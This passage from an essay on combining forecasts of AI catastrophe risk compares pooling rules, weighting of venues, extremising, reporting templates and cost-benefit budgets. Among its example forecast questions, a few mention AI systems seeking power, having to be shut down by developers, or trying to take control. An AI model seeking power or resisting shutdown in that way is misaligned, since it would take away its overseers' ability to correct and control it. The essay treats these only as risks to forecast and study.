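Suppose participants at every venue accept that a discovery is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The analyst can update each venue's estimate and then pool the results, or pool the original estimates and then update the pooled one.

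| Order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean extremised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update, then pool | 56.6% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| Pool, then update | 62.1% | 57.4% | 33.2% |

A rule is called externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the venues update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a logarithmic pool has this property if its weights add up to one. Extremising by 1.5 makes the weights add up to 1.5, so evidence that should raise the odds tenfold raises them about 32-fold when the venues update first. This is a serious defect for AI risk, where most new evidence is public and reaches every venue.

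In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew count even pools whose weights don't add up to one as externally Bayesian, but they define the property for evidence that completely rules out some possibilities. Such evidence leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities unchanged, but evidence about AI is rarely so decisive.

They also doubt that the arithmetic mean's failure matters much. In their example, two equally good judges of horses disagree about whether Sugar won yesterday's race, and then learn that she did. The judge who thought this more likely should now get more weight. Under a theorem they credit to Howard Raiffa, each person's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 100%. The discovery above would change the weights of the panel, the AI models and the safety leaders from a third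 each to 21%, 31% and 48%. Averaging the updated estimates with those weights gives 62.1%, the same result as pooling first and then updating. An analyst can therefore keep the arithmetic mean consistent, but only by changing the weights whenever new evidence arrives.

### Merging outcomes

An advantage of the arithmetic mean over the logarithmic pool is that splitting a question into parts doesn't change the pooled total. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Anna attributes 10 percentage points to misuse by people and 2 to AI acting on its own, and Ben does the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 12% under either rule. If the analyst instead pools the three outcomes (misuse, AI acting on its own and no catastrophe), the arithmetic mean still gives a total of 12%, but the logarithmic pool gives 9.2%. That figure is lower only because the questionnaire asked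 about the two causes separately.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can be both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are merged, except the trivial one that copies one expert and ignores the rest. It also reports that critics such as the statistician Dennis Lindley replied that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one.

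*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further, arguing that consistency under merging can be a flaw. In its example, Mr. X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The detailed answers may show that one professor isn't worth listening to, which Mr. X would miss if he looked only at the merged answers about the two states. An analyst can likewise use detailed answers to an AI survey to identify unreliable respondents, even if the analyst then pools only the totals.

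For the main estimate, the practical solution is to define the outcome before pooling. If the only question is whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2100, there are no separate outcomes to merge, so the geometric mean of odds can be used. If readers also need separate figures for misuse and other causes that add up to the total, the arithmetic mean is better.

### Answers of zero

One answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, however many people disagree. Dietrich and List avoid this by defining geometric pooling only for probabilities above zero. But some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, so that definition doesn't cover their forecasts.

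Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, replaced zeros with 0.1%. That is harmless for most political questions, but here the choice of replacement value can largely determine the combined estimate. If a fourth venue's estimate of zero were added to the original three, the geometric mean of odds would be 3.8% with a replacement of 0.1% and 0.7% with a replacement of 0.0001%. The arithmetic mean would be 10.6% in both cases, and the median 8.7%.

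Estimates of zero come from individuals far more often than from whole venues, so taking the median within each venue removes nearly all of them before the venues' estimates are combined.

### Why extremising helped in geopolitical tournaments

Extremising has a good justification when people hold different information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. The pooled answer is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw different flips, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether to extremise.

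Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible answers. The questions came from the first year of a geopolitical forecasting project with about 2,000 participants.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
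| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

"Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme" gives noise near the ends of the scale as one reason. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can be far too low but not far too high, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't affect the median this way, so it needs a smaller extremizing factor.

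The other reason also applies to the median. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%. But some may have information that others lack, so the group's combined information justifies more confidence than a typical member's does. Self-rated experts, who presumably felt they were missing less, needed less extremising.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also explains that the appropriate extremising factor shrinks as people share more information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar note that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremising, because the members are well informed and work together.

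### Whether it would help with AI catastrophe

People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same public evidence, but they disagree about what it implies. The eight-week discussion between worried and sceptical forecasters is the best available test of this. If each side had been relying on facts the other lacked, exchanging them should have closed much of the gap, but the two groups' medians stayed more than a hundredfold apart.

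Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give a formula for the factor when n forecasters each have a share δ of all the relevant information, and any two have a fraction λ of their information in common:

factor = g × √((1 − δ)/(1 − gδ)), where g = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ)

The factor multiplies probit scores, which are on a scale similar to log-odds. For three venues that each have 30% of the relevant information, it is 3.0 if any two venues share a fifth of their information, 1.7 if they share half and 1.09 if they share nine-tenths. The last case seems closest to AI risk, and a factor of 1.09 would lower the pooled estimate only from about 12% to 10%.

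Even that may be the wrong direction. The formula assumes that someone without any evidence would say 50%, which is strange for an event as unusual as the death of a tenth of humanity. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that extremising should, more precisely, move an average away from the prior probability, meaning what people would have said before seeing their own evidence. In log-odds,

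adjusted = prior + a × (pooled − prior)

With a = 1.5 and a pooled estimate of 11.9%, the result depends mainly on the prior.

| Prior probability | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 17.8% |
| 1% | 33.0% |

A forecaster who feels ignorant about AI might fall back on an estimate near zero, because no such catastrophe has ever happened, or on the 5% that appears in many surveys. In either case, the usual formula lowers the estimate when it should raise it.

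Organisers of a geopolitical tournament can also find the best extremising factor by trying several on resolved questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a pooling formula with a single such parameter and tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. There are no resolved catastrophe questions to fit this parameter to. In later research, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best factor was below one, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. Extremising the main estimate of AI catastrophe risk is therefore not defensible.

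### Samotsvety's aggregate

In 2022, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest, took the geometric mean of the odds for the remaining nine, and published the result, 25%, without extremising it.

The trimming made little difference. The published figures imply an aggregate of about 27% with the two dropped forecasts included. The choice of forecasters mattered more. The five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining had an aggregate of 14%, which is 0.72 lower in log-odds.

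The method suited the group well because its members had discussed a long report on power-seeking AI section by section over several weeks, so they shared much of their information. Trimming also limited the influence any one very confident member could have in such a small group. The method would be less suitable for combining three or four venues, where dropping the highest and lowest estimates could discard most of the evidence.

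### Weights by venue or by person

Every rule can be weighted, though how to weight the median is less obvious. Giving each person or model the same weight lets the largest survey dominate. The expert panel has 339 members, the safety leaders' survey had 59 respondents and AIRO has four models, so the panel gets 84% of the total weight, and the geometric mean of odds falls from 11.9% to 6.5%.

A venue's bias doesn't shrink as more people answer, so weighting venues by their number of respondents would be right only if errors were purely individual. Suppose the bias has a variance of 1 in log-odds and individual errors have a variance of 4. The panel's error variance is then 1 + 4/339, or 1.01, and the safety leaders' is 1 + 4/59, or 1.07. The panel should therefore get about 6% more weight than the safety leaders, whereas weighting by respondents would give it almost six times as much. Equal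 weight per venue is a much better approximation.

Weighting by venue requires a rule about what counts as a venue. Without one, an analyst could triple the weight of worried researchers by listing three surveys of them separately. Surveys that draw on the same people should share one venue's weight.

### Weights by scored accuracy

The best-known system of performance weights is Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and earth scientists use to combine expert judgements. Experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for test quantities whose true values the analyst knows. Each expert gets a calibration score, which depends on how plausible it is that their ranges contain the true value as often as they should (90% of the time for a 90% range, for example), and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores,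 or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Weighting people by their accuracy on test questions works when those questions call for the same skill as the real ones. For AI catastrophe, the closest thing to a test is the set of resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, but accuracy on them was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. Weighting people by that accuracy would mostly add noise.

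Someone who thinks only the AI questions are relevant could use Raiffa's theorem to set the weights. The experts gave the four AI results between 2.8 and 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, depending on how independent the results are. If the two groups start with equal weight, the experts end up with between 74% and 98% of the total. The arithmetic mean of the 2022 estimates, 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, would rise from 7.1% to between 9.4% and 11.9%. But this rewards the experts for predicting test scores, which may have little to do with how well they judge danger. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology.

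An analyst could also learn the weights gradually. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a procedure that adjusts the weights after every outcome, and prove that its total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. The average shortfall per question shrinks, but cutting its guaranteed limit to a tenth takes 100 times as many questions. Weights fitted to few questions can easily make the combined estimate worse. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that simple linear pooling frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which often overfit, meaning they fit chance patterns in past data.

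### Counting a survey twice

Dependence between venues is a better reason than past accuracy to depart from equal weights. Suppose an AI model's independent forecast would have been as accurate as the expert panel's, with independent errors, but the model is given the panel's estimate and moves halfway towards it in log-odds. Its forecast is then already the equal-weight average of the two views, so averaging it with the panel's estimate gives the panel 75% of the weight.

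In the example, the panel's estimate is 5% and the AI models' is 12.3%. If the models' estimate had moved halfway toward the panel's, it was originally 27%. Combining 5% and 27% correctly gives 12.3%, whereas averaging the published figures gives 7.9%.

A general formula leads to the same conclusion. Let σₛ and σₐ be the standard deviations of the survey's and the AI forecast's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. The most accurate weighted average of their log-odds gives the survey a weight of

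(σₐ² − ρσₛσₐ) / (σₛ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₛσₐ)

and the AI forecast the rest. If σₛ is 1, moving halfway makes both σₐ and ρ equal to 0.71. The top line is then zero, so the survey should get no weight beyond what it already has inside the AI forecast.

If we add the safety leaders and assume that they are equally accurate and independent of both, the right weights are two-thirds for the AI forecast and one-third for the leaders. The pooled estimate is then 15.8%. Equal weights give 11.9%, which is lower because they count the panel's low estimate one and a half times.

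The formula is very sensitive to the correlation. With the same standard deviations but a correlation of 0.5, the survey's weight is 18%, and the pooled estimate for the survey and the AI forecast is 10.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, the weight is −60% and the estimate is 20.2%, which is higher than either input. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also found that its combined distribution was quite sensitive to dependence. Nobody has measured the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, so an analyst who uses precise dependence weights has to assume a value, and that assumption largely determines the pooled estimate.

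A cruder but safer correction is to average the estimates from the panel and the AI models first, then give that average the same weight as the safety leaders' estimate, which produces 14.5%. This requires only the judgement that two of the three venues are closely related, not an exact correlation. If the AI models' estimates turn out to depend little on the panel's figure, equal weights would have been better, so the analyst should show both results.

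### The "surprisingly popular" method

Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find a well-informed minority without knowing anyone's track record. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. If the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" gets more votes than predicted, so the method picks it even if most people say yes.

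The 2022 tournament collected both kinds of answer. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, so low estimates were surprisingly popular relative to their predictions. But this may only show that worried people spend time with other worried people. The method works only if the people who are right also have a better idea of what others think, and on AI risk each camp believes it understands the other's mistake.

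Researchers can look up state capitals and count how often the method was right. They can't do that for AI catastrophe, and success on trivia is poor evidence that the method can settle a disagreement about the future. The predictions are worth collecting to learn how well the camps understand each other, but they shouldn't determine the pooled estimate.

### Which rule for which purpose

The median is the best default for summarising the answers within one venue. Zeros, careless answers and a few extreme opinions hardly affect it, and most venues publish it. If the individual answers are available and nobody answered zero, a trimmed geometric mean of odds like Samotsvety's is a good alternative.

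The most defensible main rule for combining venues is the geometric mean of odds, with equal weight for each independent group of venues. It works on the same scale as the bias corrections and handles shared evidence consistently. However, one venue with an extremely low estimate can greatly lower the result.

The arithmetic mean is better for a decision-maker who thinks one venue is probably right but can't tell which, or who needs the risks from separate causes to add up. Choosing it merely because it gives a higher number would be hard to defend.

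Another option, described by Elkin and Pettigrew, is to keep the whole range from the lowest estimate to the highest, here 5% to 25%, instead of choosing a single number. This method is both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are merged, which no reasonable single-number rule can be. After the tenfold evidence, for example, the range would become 34% to 77%. The drawbacks are that a range may not settle a decision and that one venue with an outlying estimate can make it very wide.

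The analyst should choose the main rule before seeing the results and publish the results from the other rules next to it. With four venues, the geometric mean of odds gives 9.0%, which would be reported alongside the arithmetic mean of 11.5% and the median of 8.7%. Adding the superforecasters changed the results about as much as switching rules does, so the analyst should justify the list of venues as carefully as the rule.

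## Reporting the result and using it in a decision

The same estimates can give quite different answers under different corrections and pooling rules, so a pooled figure means little unless readers can see how the analyst reached it. A report should give the exact question, each venue's raw and corrected figures, the anchor, the results under several rules, and an interval that allows for shared bias.

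### A template, filled in

The question is how likely AI is to cause, by the end of 2050, an event in which at least 10% of the people alive die within five years. The anchor is a stated prior on bias. It assumes that, after the corrections, both the bias shared by all the venues and each venue's own remaining bias have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds.

| Venue | Published figure | Restated for 2050 | Added to log-odds | Corrected |
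|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 2% by 2050 | 2% | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| AIRO's four AI models, September 2026 | 6% by 2050 | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.6 | 1.3% |
| Metaculus, 2025–2026 | 8.75% by 2100 | 2.9% | 0.15 | 3.4% |

The corrections for superforecasters and Metaculus are the midpoints of the ranges defended earlier. Both ranges were for 2100, so using them for 2050 is an extra assumption.

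| Result | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds (main rule) | 2.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.3% |
| Median | 2.9% |
| Main rule, without the AI models | 2.2% |
| Main rule, without Metaculus | 2.7% |
| Main rule, with laboratory staff added at 7% | 3.4% |
| 95% interval for the main rule | 0.3% to 21% |

The report should also list what the analyst left out and why. Here that includes the AI researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25%, which are for extinction or disempowerment, and Amodei's 25%, which has no defined outcome or deadline.

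A one-line summary would be "about 3%, and plausibly anywhere from 0.3% to 21%". That interval is much wider than the range of the corrected figures, 1.3% to 6%, because the venues could all be wrong in the same direction.

A calculation that needs a single probability should use a figure above 2.9%. If the true value were equally likely to be 0.3% or 21%, the chance of a catastrophe would be their average, almost 11%, even though their midpoint in log-odds is 2.9%. Averaging over the whole distribution behind the interval gives about 4.8%.

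### When a wide interval is enough

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. On average it pays when the probability of catastrophe is greater than C/L. If it costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of losses, the threshold is 0.1%. The whole interval is above that, so people at opposite ends of it should agree to act. If the same precaution costs $50 billion, the threshold is 5%, which falls inside the interval, so the interval doesn't show whether the precaution is worthwhile. Both conclusions also hold for the wider interval of 0.6% to 32% calculated earlier for four venues averaging 5%.

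A decision-maker with a 5% threshold could decline a precaution because the average is 4.8%. But if the shared bias has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the average rises to 5.5%, which reverses the decision. When a decision is this close, it is better to look for a precaution that is cheaper or easy to undo than to argue about small differences in the estimate.

It helps to set the threshold before seeing the estimate. AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept (AIGI, 2025).

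The preventable loss L is often harder to estimate than the probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure treats the 0.1% as percentage points and applies it to a population of about 8.2 billion, so it doesn't depend on the level of risk as long as the risk is at least that large. If mathematicians could instead remove only a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number of lives saved would depend on its level, and would be about 250,000 at a risk of 3% and about 33,000 at 0.4%.

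Forecasts also include the precautions that forecasters expect other people to take. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If a government did nothing because the panel's estimate was only 2%, it might therefore remove one of the precautions that kept the estimate low. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* made the same point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the risk of extinction from one would be near zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that deflection was unnecessary.

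### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a probability of extinction to calculate a budget. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the model, people can give up some consumption each year for ten years to reduce a single extinction risk at the end of the decade. At most half of the risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations have no value in the model.

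With a 1% risk, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. With Jones's other baseline values, the best share of GDP, s, for an initial risk δ solves

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ × (1 − s)²

The left side of the equation reflects diminishing returns to spending, and (1 − s)² reflects the growing sacrifice as people consume less. Jones gives the results for 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and solving the equation gives the others.

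| Extinction risk over the decade | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% |

Raising the risk twentyfold, from 0.5% to 10%, raises the best budget less than fivefold. But the best budget is zero below a risk of about 0.24%, so a small difference in risk near that threshold can determine whether to spend anything.

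Unfortunately, the pooled estimate of 2.9% by 2050 doesn't settle whether to spend anything. The 2022 forecasters put the risk of extinction at 18–25% of their figure for AI catastrophe, so the pooled estimate corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.5–0.7%, or 0.2–0.3% per decade at a constant hazard. At that risk, the best budget is between nothing and 2.7% of GDP. The top of the interval, 21%, would justify spending more than a fifth of GDP. The budget should probably be higher in each case, because the calculation ignores deaths in catastrophes short of extinction and because Jones's input is the risk without any precautions.

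Other inputs matter as much as the probability. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $10 million lowers the budget to 8.3% of GDP, exactly as halving the risk does. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the budget is 7.2%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the budget was zero in only 13% of simulations.

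Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appeal to the distant future, supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

### Changes and ratios

Comparing two estimates from the same venue avoids some of these difficulties. If the venue's bias adds the same amount b to its log-odds both times, then

(x₂ + b) − (x₁ + b) = x₂ − x₁

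and the bias cancels. The difference in log-odds is correct even if both levels are wrong.

The expert panel's median risk of AI catastrophe is about five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, both for 2050 (5% against 1%) and for 2100. If the panel's log-odds are too low by 1, the correct figures for 2050 are 12.5% and 2.7%. The risk is then 4.7 times as high under rapid progress, and the ratio of the odds is 5.2 with or without the correction. Someone who rejects the panel's risk levels can still accept its judgement that the speed of progress matters a great deal.

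A ratio is even more useful when it is tied to an observable event. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. A health agency could plan for AI meeting those benchmarks without deciding whether 0.3% is right.

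Ratios fail when the bias changes between the two estimates, and a change of membership is the most obvious cause. AIRO's median can move when a new model replaces an old one, even if no model changes its estimate. Its organisers could run the old and new models together for a few weeks and publish the difference. The expert panel has a better safeguard, because researchers can compare the same people's answers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute measured changes in views about AI's impact by 2040 among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both in 2025 and in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Newcomers could not have caused those increases, though the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

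The bias can also depend on the size of the risk. If forecasters' log-odds are always 0.8 times what they should be, the panel's 1% and 5% for 2050 should be 0.3% and 2.5%, nearly an eightfold difference instead of a fivefold one. Alarming news between two surveys could also affect who answers and how freely they answer.

Even a correct ratio doesn't show how much a precaution is worth. Multiplying the odds by 5.2 adds 0.4 percentage points to a risk of 0.1% but 16 points to a risk of 5%. Ratios are good for deciding what to watch and which policies to examine first, but setting a budget requires an estimate of the absolute risk.

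### The case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) would keep even a carefully documented estimate out of public policy. It gives only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. For AI, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions or deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

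Another is to calculate the risk from a theory that both sides accept. No such theory exists for AI, and progress since 2024 has been limited. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists unresolved questions about how to structure risk models, what evidence to use and how to validate the models. It doesn't propose a complete quantitative model for any specific risk.

The last is to point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk without anyone noticing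 from their scores.

Combining the forecasts doesn't answer these objections. Shendruk describes it as turning many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments have to justify themselves to the people they restrict, so they should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden people who might see the risk as speculation.

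Harford doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what form the computers would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed laptops and game consoles. Likewise, an accurate P(doom), as such estimates are popularly called, wouldn't show what to regulate or how a disaster would begin.

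### Why others use them anyway

Defenders of these probabilities reply that a government that refuses to state a number still makes a judgement about the risk. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is at least 5%, a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower, unless it doubts that the precaution works or has some other reason to refuse.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for one they think is biased in an unknown direction. The alternative to a number is a phrase such as "fairly unlikely", which could mean 5% to one official and 25% to another. The essay also responds to the objection that nobody knows anything about AI's future. It argues that complete ignorance would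 mean saying 50%, which most people find absurd, so they must think they know something.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely accept the argument for giving probabilities to one-off events. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the results. They also support policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, which are close to the policies one would choose using the 0.1% threshold.

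The two sides disagree about what to do when an expensive restriction might be justified but nobody can defend a particular probability. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they discuss only the biases that would make estimates too high. People who rely on expected costs and benefits don't favor inaction by default, so they consider an underestimate as serious a mistake as an overestimate. More forecasting can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about when a government may act.

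They also disagree about whether restrictions would work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, restrictions prevent no loss, and no probability of catastrophe could justify them. A commenter on their essay objected that if forecasts of the risk are unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

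Their argument about track records is weaker than the figure of a hundred million questions suggests. The figure is so large because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is less than 5%. Such a test could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but a forecaster who passed it could still be wrong about AI catastrophe.

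### Questions that would help more

Smaller harms could supply those rare events. AIRO already has questions about epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents caused by misaligned AI, at several levels of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage as an example. The organisers would need to choose events that are reasonably independent, since one large cyberattack could settle dozens of questions at once.

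The expert panel's median forecasts also imply roughly a 15% chance that by 2031 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A power failure that killed 50 people would be much stronger evidence about engineering standards than about whether AI systems might try to take control.

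The institute has looked more systematically for informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

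The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer should change a forecaster's estimate on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1%. If an event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 5%, learning whether it happens moves her estimate by 0.8 percentage points on average, counting the small fall if it doesn't. If an event has a 0.1% chance and would raise her estimate to 50%, the average movement is only 0.1 points. Asking about the second event is therefore a poor use of time, even though it would change her estimate far more if it happened.

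The table shows the questions that scored highest with the superforecasters and the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible score.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
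| Deep learning revenue keeps growing fast | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best platform question (success in aligning superintelligent AI) | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even the best question scored only 6% of the maximum, so no single event on the list would come close to resolving these forecasters' uncertainty about the risk.

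The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also put a lot of weight on whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. A government that wants both groups to accept its warning signs should therefore include some that each group finds informative, and state in advance what it will do if one of them appears.

The study was small, and producing the questions took a lot of work. All the experts were very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of worry from those of forecasting skill. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how their own views will change, which may be poor. The researchers suggest checking these predictions when the first questions resolve in 2030.
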